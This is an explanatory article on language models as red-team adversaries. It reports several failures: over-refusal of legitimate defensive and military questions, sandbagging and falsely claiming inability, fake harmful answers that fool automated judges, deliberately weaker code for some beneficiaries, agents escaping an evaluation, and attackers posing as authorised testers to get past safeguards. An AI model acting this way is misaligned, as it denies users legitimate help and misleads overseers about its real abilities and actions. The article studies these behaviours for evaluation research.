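# Language Models as Adversaries in Security Exercises, Wargames and Legal Simulations

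## Adversary roles for language models, and what full effort means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play the opponent in exercises meant to find weak points in a plan or a defence. Acting out an opponent for this purpose is usually called red teaming, and it is much older than the models. The University at Albany (2019) defines red teaming broadly, as any activity that simulates an adversary's decisions or behaviour and uses the measured results to inform or improve a defence. By military convention, the adversary is Red and the defender is Blue.

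In a security exercise, the model is the attacker. A company might build a copy of its office network, give the model one employee's password and a command line, and tell it to reach the payroll database while the company's security staff try to detect it. In a wargame, the model is the enemy commander. In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen, Atalan and Tadross imagine student officers fighting an AI that replicates an enemy's doctrine and strategic culture. In a simulated dispute, the model is opposing counsel. A lawyer defending a builder against a claim for late completion could give the model the contract and the site diary, and have it cross-examine the builder as the other side's advocate would.

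### Emulation and wargames

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* in its glossary as a group authorised and organised to emulate a potential adversary's attack. The scope of an exercise is the set of targets and actions that the authorisation covers. A model that breaks into an outside supplier to reach the payroll database has left the scope, even if the route is clever.

Adversary emulation is a narrower form of red teaming in which Red reproduces the known goals and techniques of one particular attacker. The usual reference is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation and Red Teaming* describes it as a common language for red teams. Each entry covers one thing attackers do, such as copying passwords out of a computer's memory. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* show how a team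 can turn the catalogue into a script. For the hacking group APT3, MITRE's staff collected the behaviour described in public threat reports, arranged it into phases, and added a cheat sheet of commands that produce similar behaviour with common red-team tools. Operators were to act generally like APT3 but had some latitude in the details. MITRE admits that the plans are limited because few public reports describe how attackers chain techniques together or work at the keyboard. MITRE wrote the plans for human teams, but an organiser could paste one into a model's instructions.

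A wargame is a structured simulation of conflict in which the players' decisions change what happens next. NATO's wargaming handbook bases its definition on players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. A wargame also needs an adjudicator to decide what each move achieves. The adjudicator can be a person, a set of rules or another model. In large military games, a control group called the white cell fills this role.

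How easily a wargame can be automated depends partly on how freely the players may move. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) distinguishes quantitative games from qualitative ones. In a quantitative game, players pick from a fixed menu of moves and the rules determine the consequences. In a qualitative game, players describe in their own words what they would do, and anything possible in real life is a valid move. Programs have played quantitative games for decades, but they could not play qualitative games until language models could read a situation and write a plan. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that military organisations have begun using the models in these open-ended games.

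### One turn of a model-run adversary

A language model carries nothing over from one call to the next unless someone puts it in the input. The scaffold, the software around the model, therefore assembles new input text for every turn.

Hogan and Brennen's open-source program Snow Globe uses about the simplest scaffold that works. In one of its games, two models lead the fictional countries of Azuristan and Crimsonia, which both want a disputed province. Each model receives a persona (for instance, one whose goal is to preserve Azuristan's sovereignty even if that means starting a war), the history of the game so far, and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Neither model sees the other's answer. Another model call, acting as adjudicator, combines both plans into a narrative of what happens next, with the instruction "Include unexpected consequences." The program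 adds this narrative to the history and begins the next turn.

Even a one-sentence persona changes the outcome. Hogan and Brennen ran the game 20 times for each pairing of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 game with two "doves", 4 with a dove and a "hawk", and 14 with two hawks. They caution against reading much into the exact frequencies.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses a fuller turn structure in a simulated nuclear crisis between two states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

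1. **Role instructions.** A model playing Premier Beta reads that he is an experienced party leader, cunning and unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures. It also reads an intelligence assessment of its opponent.
2. **State of the game.** The model learns what the crisis is about, how the balance of territory stands and what forces it has. Beta starts with 140 army divisions and 347 nuclear warheads against the other side's 1,944.
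3. **Memory.** The scaffold gives recent turns more weight and lets older ones fade. It makes an exception for occasions when the opponent went far beyond its stated intentions, which stay prominent for the rest of the game.
4. **Plan.** The model first writes a reflection on the situation, on the opponent's credibility and on its own skill at forecasting. It then predicts the opponent's next action and states how confident it is.
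5. **Move.** The model issues a public signal of what it intends and separately chooses a private action, which need not match. The options run from surrender to thermonuclear war, and the model sees them only as verbal descriptions, without numbers. It must also explain how its action fits its forecast.
6. **Adjudication.** Both sides' actions take effect at once, under fixed rules. The side that escalated further gains territory in proportion to the difference, and both lose forces. An action at the nuclear level carries a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushes it one to three steps higher, and only the side that suffered the accident learns that it was one.

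The game ends when one side's advantage in territory reaches a set threshold, when a side surrenders, when both launch all-out nuclear war together, or after 40 turns.

When a model writes down its plan before each move, a reader of the record can tell whether it never thought of the strong move or described it and then did something milder. This check is imperfect because the written rationale may not be what produced the choice, and Payne discusses evidence on both sides of that question.

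The other two roles use the same loop with a different adjudicator. In a security exercise, the network's response determines most outcomes, because a command either gains access to the machine or fails. In a mock hearing, a human or model judge decides. A language model adjudicator can hide weak play. Hogan and Brennen found that their model adjudicator sometimes departed from the players' stated plans and invented new ones, so adjudication may make a vague plan look better than it was.

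### Why a hostile role can conflict with a model's training

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of a model's training, teaches it to continue all kinds of text, including battle plans, hacking manuals and closing speeches. Post-training then turns the model into a chat assistant. Developers train it on examples of good replies and also have it generate its own answers. Human raters or another model score these answers against preferences or written rules, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely.

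This stage produces refusals, because developers reward the model for declining requests that look dangerous. It also produces the leanings that people loosely call a model's values, such as honesty and a reluctance to cause harm, and its default manner, which tends to be courteous, balanced and quick to add a caveat.

A model is assigned a hostile role in a few paragraphs of instructions, which may conflict with habits it learned from training on thousands of scored answers. The role may be an attacker who breaks into machines or an enemy commander who deceives and kills. Opposing counsel does nothing forbidden, but must press one side of a case and unsettle an honest witness, which conflicts with a trained habit of balance. The model may refuse, saying openly that it will not do the task, or deflect with a reply too general or off the point to be used. It may also produce a complete plan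 that is milder than the role requires.

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, looked for this conflict in fiction. They had leading chat models play 800 characters in four equal groups, from moral paragons to villains, and told each model that it was an expert actor. Other models marked every lapse from the character's given traits. Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came between flawed but well-meaning characters (3.14) and egoists (2.71), so the models had trouble with selfishness even without outright malice. They did worst with traits such as "manipulative" and "deceitful", which an enemy commander needs.

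Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' difficulty in playing villains. Their results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because they compared kinds of character rather than the same model before and after the training. Villains might be harder to write for other reasons. Post-training also does not rule out hostile play, since the models in Payne's crisis game bluffed their opponents and used nuclear weapons. Payne leaves open when a trained preference for de-escalation overrides the strategy a model has reached by reasoning.

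### The effort gap

Asking whether a model is "really trying" invites speculation about its inner life. A difference between two scores is easier to work with. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show the full ability it has: clearer instructions, planning steps, better tools, more attempts, further training. Let S(e) be the model's average score for the role's goal under elicitation e, and let e₀ stand for ordinary instructions. Then:

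**effort gap = (the highest S(e) among all the methods tried) − S(e₀)**

Ordinary instructions are one of the methods tried, so the gap cannot be negative. The opponent, the scope and the adjudicator must stay the same throughout, and points won outside the scope do not count.

Suppose an exercise gives the attacker ten objectives. The model reaches three on average under ordinary instructions, four with a reworded brief, and six with a scaffold that has explicit planning steps, so the effort gap is three objectives. If another team later finds a method that gets the unchanged model to eight, the gap becomes five.

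The measured gap is therefore only a lower bound on the true gap, which would use the best score under any possible method. Nobody can try every method, and the highest score among those tried may fall short of the best possible score but can't exceed it. A measured gap of zero is weak evidence of full effort, because the gap would also be zero if the model were sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability while appearing to try) under every method tried.

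The bound is reliable only if the winning method is scored again on fresh runs, because scores vary from run to run and the best of twenty noisy averages will partly reflect luck. The method must also draw out ability that the model already has. A hint containing the administrator's password would raise the score but reveal nothing about effort. Further training is a borderline case because it can teach new skills as well as release old ones. Refusal rates vary widely with wording and setting, and a model that refuses half its tasks can have the same gap as a model with a badly written brief, so telling unwillingness from inability takes further tests.

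### Strength and fidelity

The formula measures adversary strength, which is how well Red's plans achieve the goal assigned to Red. Adversary fidelity, which is how closely Red behaves like the actor it represents, is a separate quality. If that actor makes mistakes, a faithful player should sometimes play badly. For example, suppose patient, quiet pressure would win Premier Beta the disputed territory. A strong player would apply that pressure, but Beta is prone to dramatic gestures, so a faithful player would sometimes make one that loses him the advantage.

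However, the model should play badly in the same way that enemy would. A model whose training inclines it towards compromise will also lose ground, and its losses will look the same as Beta's on the scoreboard. Only a comparison with what is known about the real actor can distinguish them. Human analysts make a related error called mirror-imaging, which the University at Albany's glossary defines as assuming that an adversary shares one's own values, perceptions and goals.

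Which quality matters more depends on the purpose of the exercise. A company that wants to know whether any competent intruder could reach its payroll needs a strong adversary. A team rehearsing against APT3 wants Red to keep to APT3's habits even when an easier attack is available, and Red can lose points by doing so while still making a full effort.

Human organisers have argued over this distinction, most famously in Millennium Challenge 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted, with over 13,500 service members and a mixture of live and simulated forces. It assessed a concept of fast, high-technology war. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a Gulf power resembling Iraq or Iran. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), which drew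 on interviews with most of the senior officials involved, Van Riper struck first with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats and sank 19 American ships, including the carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. The white cell refloated the ships, and later forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying Blue's troops and ordered it to move its air defences into the open.

Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in 2024. On 29 July he announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying this did not match the "persona" of the general Van Riper was playing. Van Riper answered that the persona he had worked from clearly included a readiness to use chemical weapons. Red asked again on 1 August and was refused for a different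 reason, that Blue's response would have needed a higher level of secrecy than the exercise allowed. The change of reason suggests that the appeal to fidelity was at least partly a matter of convenience, but this is one side's account, and Zenko notes that Van Riper arrived already sceptical of the concepts under test.

General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, told reporters in the briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) that Red was freethinking but "not unconstrained", because time, troops and equipment were limited. Zenko adds that the live landing had a window of only 36 hours. These limits were a fair reason to refloat the fleet so that thousands of soldiers could train, but they do not make Blue's later success a test of the concept. The command conceded in its final report, in a passage that Zenko quotes, that the controllers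 constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted."

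## Refusals when a request resembles an attack

An exercise has no adversary if the model assigned that role refuses to play it. Researchers have measured refusals mainly outside exercises, by counting how often models refuse requests for help with security or military work. The most detailed count covers defenders whose questions sounded like an attacker's.

### A student defence competition

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI analysed 2,390 requests for help from the competition. All the requests came from the defending side, so any refusal turned away a legitimate user.

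Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent, for an overall rate of 12.2 per cent. All three models date from 2024, and these rates are now out of date.

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to" or "against my guidelines". They counted flat refusals, polite deflections and vague answers together. The search also caught phrases like "could be used for", which can appear in a helpful answer. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35 per cent, while the phrase search had flagged 50 per cent. The true refusal rates were therefore probably lower than the published ones, though comparisons between groups of prompts may still hold.

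In the main comparison, the models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained one of eleven attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", and 11.2 per cent of the rest. The two groups contain different requests, although Campbell and colleagues call them equivalent in meaning, and students who typed "payload" may have wanted riskier things. The published percentages also imply that only about 120 prompts contained a listed word, so roughly seven in eight refusals were of prompts without one.

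More surprisingly, the models refused 21.8 per cent of the time when a prompt contained a phrase like "blue team" or "authorized", against 11.6 per cent without one. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people who want to trick them often claim to be authorised.

The team tested whether the phrases themselves caused refusals by having refused prompts rewritten without them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model's answers vary from run to run and a refused prompt will sometimes succeed unchanged on a second attempt. The team reports no rerun of the original wording. The study's highest refusal rate, 50 per cent for prompts with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, is based on only about ten prompts, estimated with the same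 arithmetic as before.

### What the models reacted to

If a short list of words explains so few refusals, something else must set them off. Campbell and colleagues looked for it with embeddings. An embedding turns a text into a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team trained a classifier to predict from a prompt's embedding whether the model would refuse, and scored it on prompts it had not seen:

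**AUC = the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen answered one**

The embeddings predicted refusals with a score of 0.827, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier based only on whether the prompt contained attack words or claims of authorisation scored 0.572, barely better than guessing. Refused prompts also sat close together. Among their ten nearest neighbours, 32.7 per cent were also refused, compared with 12.3 per cent for answered prompts.

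Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to refuse requests close in meaning to harmful ones, and that these include ordinary defensive questions. For example, a defender and an intruder would both ask "How does this persistence mechanism work?" to learn how an intruder keeps access to a machine.

The evidence loosely supports this reading. About 95 per cent of the prompts contained none of the eleven words, so the word list could hardly have ranked them well even if the words strongly affected refusals where they appeared. Embeddings capture topic, tone and phrasing together, so a high score does not show which of these the models responded to. The results by task are also mixed. The models refused 34.3 per cent of requests about analysing malware and none about analysing logs, which fits the theory. But they refused requests about system hardening most often (43.8 per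 cent), even though hardening means tightening a machine's settings and has little in common with an attack.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, possibly because of the urgency. This effect disappeared when the request included attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

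### Measurements on 2026 models

The newest measurements show that refusals often no longer come from the model. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 vulnerable pieces of software. Each model had to find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and then write an exploit that achieves an attacker's goal. Security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working attack. Saebo and colleagues classed all the explanations and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept as safe to provide, and everything else as risky.

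Seven of the models were closed, available only through a provider's service. Five of these, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request, and they also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. Astra, which refused 28 per cent, explained flaws almost every time but refused every proof of concept. Opus 5.5, which refused 62 per cent, also refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, almost never refused, and GLM 5.3 refused none of its 1,290 requests.

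The label "safe" is a judgement, and experts sometimes disagree about it. When Saebo and colleagues compared pairs of expert ratings, one rating was safe and the other risky in about one pair in six. Even a generous allowance for this disagreement would not explain why Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93 per cent of the less dangerous proofs of concept but only 76 per cent of the more dangerous ones.

Of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, 99.5 per cent came from the provider's content filter or from an automatic switch to another model. A filter is separate software that inspects the traffic and can stop the reply whatever the model was about to write. The filter stopped Astra almost immediately in nearly every case, while Opus 4.8 used an average of about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before a refusal. In twelve cases, the filter or the model refused when a working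 proof of concept or exploit was already in the workspace.

When a model playing Red stops halfway through an attack, the cause may be the provider's filter rather than a clash between the hostile role and the model's trained habits. A stop by the filter doesn't show how the model would have played. An automatic switch to another model is harder to notice than a stop. When the filter caught a request to Opus 5.5, the service could pass the work to the older Opus 5, so an exercise that didn't record the switch could end with a different model playing Red from the one that started.

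Saebo and colleagues also tested the effect of authorisation again, by adding a realistic explanation to the start of fifty tasks, for instance that the user was testing a client's system under a written agreement. Three of the five models barely changed. Opus 5.5 became more cautious, and its compliance with safe requests fell from 53.4 per cent to between 37.0 and 50.7 per cent, depending on the explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5 per cent to between 20.8 and 50.6 per cent. The team ran each condition only once, so the small shifts may be noise, but the larger ones went in opposite directions in the two models. The backfire that Campbell and colleagues found is evidently not universal.

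Results differ again for agents that carry out attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports no lasting refusals in 400 runs in which four models attacked a test machine. Their instructions described authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent. If a model initially refused, the program repeated the authorisation once, so the result leaves out first refusals that this reminder overcame. None of the four was a leading model of 2026, and one was the small GPT-4o-mini.

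Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) found in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that refusals track the wording of a request more closely than the real target. They asked eight models to attack dummy pages that appeared under the web addresses of real organisations. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, although the attacks could not have harmed anything, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13 per cent of the time. In a more realistic test built on live websites with planted flaws, where caution would have made sense, six of the eight models refused at most 5 per cent of the time. A model examined the target, recognised a real site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

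### Questions from army veterans

Military questions also trigger refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans, one with twenty years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI.

The scoring separated kinds of failure that Campbell and colleagues had counted together. A program first searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a judge model classified the answer as a refusal for safety or policy reasons, a deflection, or a statement that the tested model lacked the information. Blank replies, which probably came from a provider's filter, formed their own category.

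| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 2.9% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% | 0.5% |

Of the 31 models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions and GPT-5 Nano the fewest. One pair of results suggests that working through a problem before replying can make a model less likely to answer. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1 per cent of the questions in its ordinary mode and 16.6 per cent in its reasoning mode.

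The veterans were asked for realistic and common questions, but also for ones that a model might treat as unsafe, so the refusal rates are high by design and do not estimate how often soldiers meet refusals in daily use. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and gains if general-purpose ones look unusable. They keep the questions private, though they offer audits to US service members and civil servants. The deflection figures are probably too low, because evasive answers with no refusal phrase were counted as answered without reaching the judge. The ranking of models is more reliable than the rates, since all the models received the same questions and three judge models agreed on at least 98.6 per cent of verdicts.

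### Asking for help and playing a role

The students and the veterans asked the models for help, not to play a role, and the models either complied or refused. In Payne's crisis game, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes from a menu of moves, so a model that refuses 95 per cent of military questions may still be usable as an enemy commander.

The most likely reason for the difference is that refusals depend mostly on whether the reply could help a real attacker, and much less on how much imaginary harm the move does. Picking "limited nuclear strike" from a list in a war between invented states gives an attacker nothing to use, while answering a veteran's question about explosives or ambushes produces instructions that would work for anyone.

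If so, refusal rates should differ across the three kinds of exercise. A security exercise should draw the most refusals, because Red's commands and exploits work on real software. In a wargame, the rate should depend on the format. Picking from a menu should cause few refusals, while a free-text game that asks for a detailed plan to sabotage a port could look much like one of the veterans' questions. Playing opposing counsel should hardly ever trigger a refusal, since the text of a hostile cross-examination is harmless.

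None of these studies tests the idea directly. The veterans' questions and the crisis game differ in subject, length and instructions as well as in form. The 400 attack runs show agents producing real attacks in a role without lasting refusals. A direct test would request the same content in three ways: as a question, as a move in a role and as an item on a menu. Until someone runs that test, organisers have little basis for using a model's refusal rate on questions to predict how it will behave as Red.

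### Should a model refuse a simulated attack?

The argument for refusing is that an attack plan still works after the exercise ends. If Red writes an exploit for a flaw in a common web server, the same file will work against every organisation that has not fixed the flaw. To measure how much such material helps, Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to build working exploits with and without a finished proof of concept. For the most dangerous class of flaw, the proof of concept raised the number of successes out of 27 from 15 to 26 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and from 21 to 26 for MiMo V2.6 Pro. The argument is weaker the further an exercise is from real targets, because a plan to seize a province of a fictional country is of little use to a real general.

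Attackers can also easily pretend to be running an exercise. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers told Claude that it was an employee of a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. An honest organiser would write almost the same words. Jones and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably check such a claim, and that a model that refused all tests of working systems would be useless to security professionals.

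One response is to ignore what the user claims about the request and judge its content. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for the same actions and differed only in its introduction. They propose rating the actions instead, by how much of an attack the reply would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise it needs, how much the reply would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

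This would both help and hinder an exercise. The red team would no longer depend on happening to find the right wording, but a request to run a complete attack rates high on offence whoever makes it. Its defensive value comes from the surrounding exercise, which the text of the request can't prove. That proof has to come from outside the conversation, which is why there are access programmes for verified defenders.

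One objection to such refusals is that they restrict defenders, who follow the rules, but not attackers, who can use unrestricted models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, faced this problem in July 2026 after autonomous agents broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first sent the attack records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events on their own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. The company added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

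The incident is good evidence that filters can lock out defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence about criminals, because the intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which had left the bounds of a cybersecurity evaluation. The study by Saebo and colleagues better supports the other half of the reply. Its three open-weight models completed between 59 and 64 per cent of the risky tasks that could be checked, so an attacker refused by Astra can download a model that completes most such tasks.

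Defenders can also switch models, as Hugging Face did. The asymmetry mostly affects organisations that have not prepared a second model or whose rules forbid the obvious ones. A Western defence ministry, for example, may not accept the three open-weight models in that test because they all come from Chinese developers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to try their commercial model on real malicious material before they need it. Exercise organisers could likewise try Red's brief on their model before the exercise.

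How much a refusal achieves depends on how much better the restricted model is at attacks than the best unrestricted one. If it is much better, refusing denies an attacker something valuable, and an exercise run without the model's help will underestimate the threat. If the two are about equal, refusing delays an attacker by an afternoon. The published figures don't establish how large the gap is. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78 per cent of the checked safe requests it accepted, which suggests it is more skilled than the open-weight models, but it refused every risky task, so its skill at those wasn't measured.

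## Plans that comply but fall short

An organiser can easily notice a refusal and look for another model. But a model may also accept the role and write a weaker plan than it could have. The exercise then continues as normal, and the organiser may wrongly conclude that Blue won because of its defence, when it won because Red's plan was weak.

### What the organiser sees

Suppose Red has one employee's password and must reach the company's payroll database. A generic plan would advise gaining a foothold, obtaining higher privileges and moving on to the target. That advice is correct for almost any network, and good human plans often start the same way, so a reader can mistake it for the outline of a more detailed plan. A reader can recognize the generic plan because it never uses the password or anything else specific to this company. Such a plan is a form of deflection, and a model adjudicator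 in a wargame may hide the problem by inventing the missing detail.

When a plan lacks a decisive step, the flaw is harder to spot because the rest of the plan is good. The plan might explain how to log in with the password, map the network and copy the database, but omit how to get from the employee's laptop to a payroll server that only administrators can reach. The organiser has to know that the attack needs this step to notice that it is missing.

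A third kind of plan includes every step but would fail if anyone tried it. Red might choose an exploit for a version of the software that the company doesn't run, or send a fleet further than its fuel allows. On a live network the command fails, and the log looks the same as after an honest mistake. In a wargame nobody carries out the plan, so the error goes unnoticed unless the adjudicator knows the subject well.

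Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can take any of these forms. The model can also give up early or claim to lack a skill. *Won't vs. Can't* (2025), a forum post about research at Anthropic, reports that Claude models sometimes falsely said they could not do a task in order to avoid something they perceived as harmful. The post's example is a drawing task given to an old model, Claude 3 Sonnet. An organiser who gets such an answer from Red will probably conclude that the model is not good enough, and will have no reason to suspect that it is unwilling.

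The controlled evidence for all this comes from single questions, writing assignments, programming and a money transfer, not from adversary exercises, so any conclusion drawn from it about Red is an inference. The closest study of a hostile role, by Yi and colleagues, scored how well models portrayed fictional villains, not how well they planned.

### Harmful-sounding answers that would not work

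In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied models that fake harmful answers. In one example, the open-weight model QwQ-32B explained how to make two nonexistent chemicals, Neuroxin-9 and Cyanide-12.

To measure how often models choose to fake an answer, the team gave more than 80 models plainly harmful requests. The team told each model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once, so it had to give up honesty by faking an answer, helpfulness by refusing, or harmlessness by complying. The instructions included balanced arguments and a worked example for each option. Each model then reasoned in writing, named its choice and wrote its answer. Because each model stated its choice, the researchers could tell a deliberately bad answer from an incompetent one.

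Many models tended to fake rather than refuse, but the team found no rule that predicts which ones. In the Gemini family, newer and larger models faked more. Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 tended to fake, Grok 3 did not, and GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. Qwen3-32B faked 19.4 per cent of the time when it reasoned before answering and 5.1 per cent when it did not, but the three smaller Qwen3 models faked slightly less with reasoning. Across 41 models, the correlation between general ability and faking was weak and not statistically significant (r = 0.21). A model's tendency to lie on a separate honesty benchmark did not predict faking either, although that comparison covered only nine models.

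The team also tested whether automated judges could detect the fakes. They told each model to write fakes, removed the refusals, and ran the rest through eight judges that researchers use to score harmful answers. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the fakes averaged 0.95 for Kimi K2, 0.93 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes, though GPT-5's averaged only 0.15. Even StrongReject and HarmScore, two judges designed to distinguish a willing answer from an accurate one, mostly rated the fakes as harmful.

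A model adjudicator in a wargame has much the same task as these judges, so it would probably accept many faulty plans too.

The experiment doesn't show how often models fake unprompted, because the instructions offered faking as an option in one test and ordered it in the other. For spontaneous cases, Panfilov and colleagues point to scattered reports. In 2025, red-team studies from OpenAI and Anthropic described models that seemed to go along with a harmful request but gave a safe answer, which misled the automated scoring. In another study they cite, Claude 3 Opus sometimes decided to pretend to accept a request and then supply unhelpful information.

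### Work that gets worse for some beneficiaries

Another line of research keeps the task the same and changes only who gains from it. In the best-known test of this kind, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the line of the instructions that described whom the code was for. The researchers tried 121 versions of that line and ran each task five times per version, for 30,250 requests in all. Another model rated the security of the code. In a sample of 85 answers, it agreed with a human annotator 91 per cent of the time on whether the code was vulnerable.

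With no client or place mentioned, 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location did not make the programming harder.

Chance could easily explain the gap in that headline comparison, because there were 120 versions of the line to compare against the baseline. Each version produced 250 programs, so the Tibet figure amounts to 68 flawed programs where the baseline rate predicts 47 or 48. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure, but it doesn't give separate rates. If that pattern holds across many versions, chance is a less likely explanation.

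In a follow-up request, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. The model built a working site with a sign-up form, a password database and a panel for managing accounts, but left out the code that checks who is logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repetition produced a site with severe flaws, and 35 per cent of the sites stored passwords insecurely. A comparable site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

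In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a broader experiment with seven models, none of them the latest from the leading laboratories. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The instructions framed each task as a competition, and some versions added that a sponsor would fund a particular cause if the model's entry won. Three judge models compared pairs of entries without seeing the causes.

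| Version tested | Compared with | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit appeal for a strong effort | Same task without the appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranks high | Winning funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Winning funds a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

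When a win would fund a harmful cause, the models wrote worse entries without refusing. The effect was strongest for grant abstracts, where the harmful version won only 29.9 per cent of the time. For incident reports, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Mentioning a sponsor probably does not explain the drop, because good causes did not lower quality in the same way. A few partial refusals may have passed the filters that removed open refusals, and judges would have marked them down.

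The models' own preferences had no measurable effect on how well they wrote. Zhou and Ackerman first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or passing different policies. Each model's choices formed a consistent ranking, but it wrote no better for outcomes near the top than for those near the bottom. They describe a similar result in the earlier study by Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, where preferences predicted the models' donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

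In the table's top row, the appeal for effort improved work that had nothing objectionable about it, so models don't give their best under ordinary instructions even when the task doesn't conflict with their values. Some of the gain may reflect the judges' preference for longer texts, since the appeal also made the entries longer. Still, an organiser who finds an effort gap in Red can't assume that the hostile role caused all of it.

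### Giving up early

An attacker on a real network fails far more often than it succeeds, so its strength depends partly on how long it keeps trying. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) measured this persistence in *Value Leakage*. They told models to send bitcoin to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. They repeated the test 50 times for each recipient and excluded refusals.

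Every model tested kept trying longer to send money to some recipients than to others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried longest when they could choose the recipient. In that condition, 68 per cent of Gemini's runs were still going when the researchers stopped them at 300 turns, after about 149 attempts. GPT-5.5 did not show this effect.

This result and the finding that preferences do not affect quality can both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model may write equally well for every beneficiary and still retry a failed action more often for some of them. The models also differ, and Betley and colleagues call their experiment exploratory. If the result carries over to security exercises, a Red working against its preferences might abandon an attack after ten failures when it would otherwise have made thirty attempts. The log would then make it look as if a hard target had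 stopped a competent attacker.

### Habit, trade-off or deception

A model may produce a weak plan because it learned to hedge in post-training and keeps hedging in a role where that is inappropriate. In that case, it is not weakening the plan on purpose and may have no stronger one.

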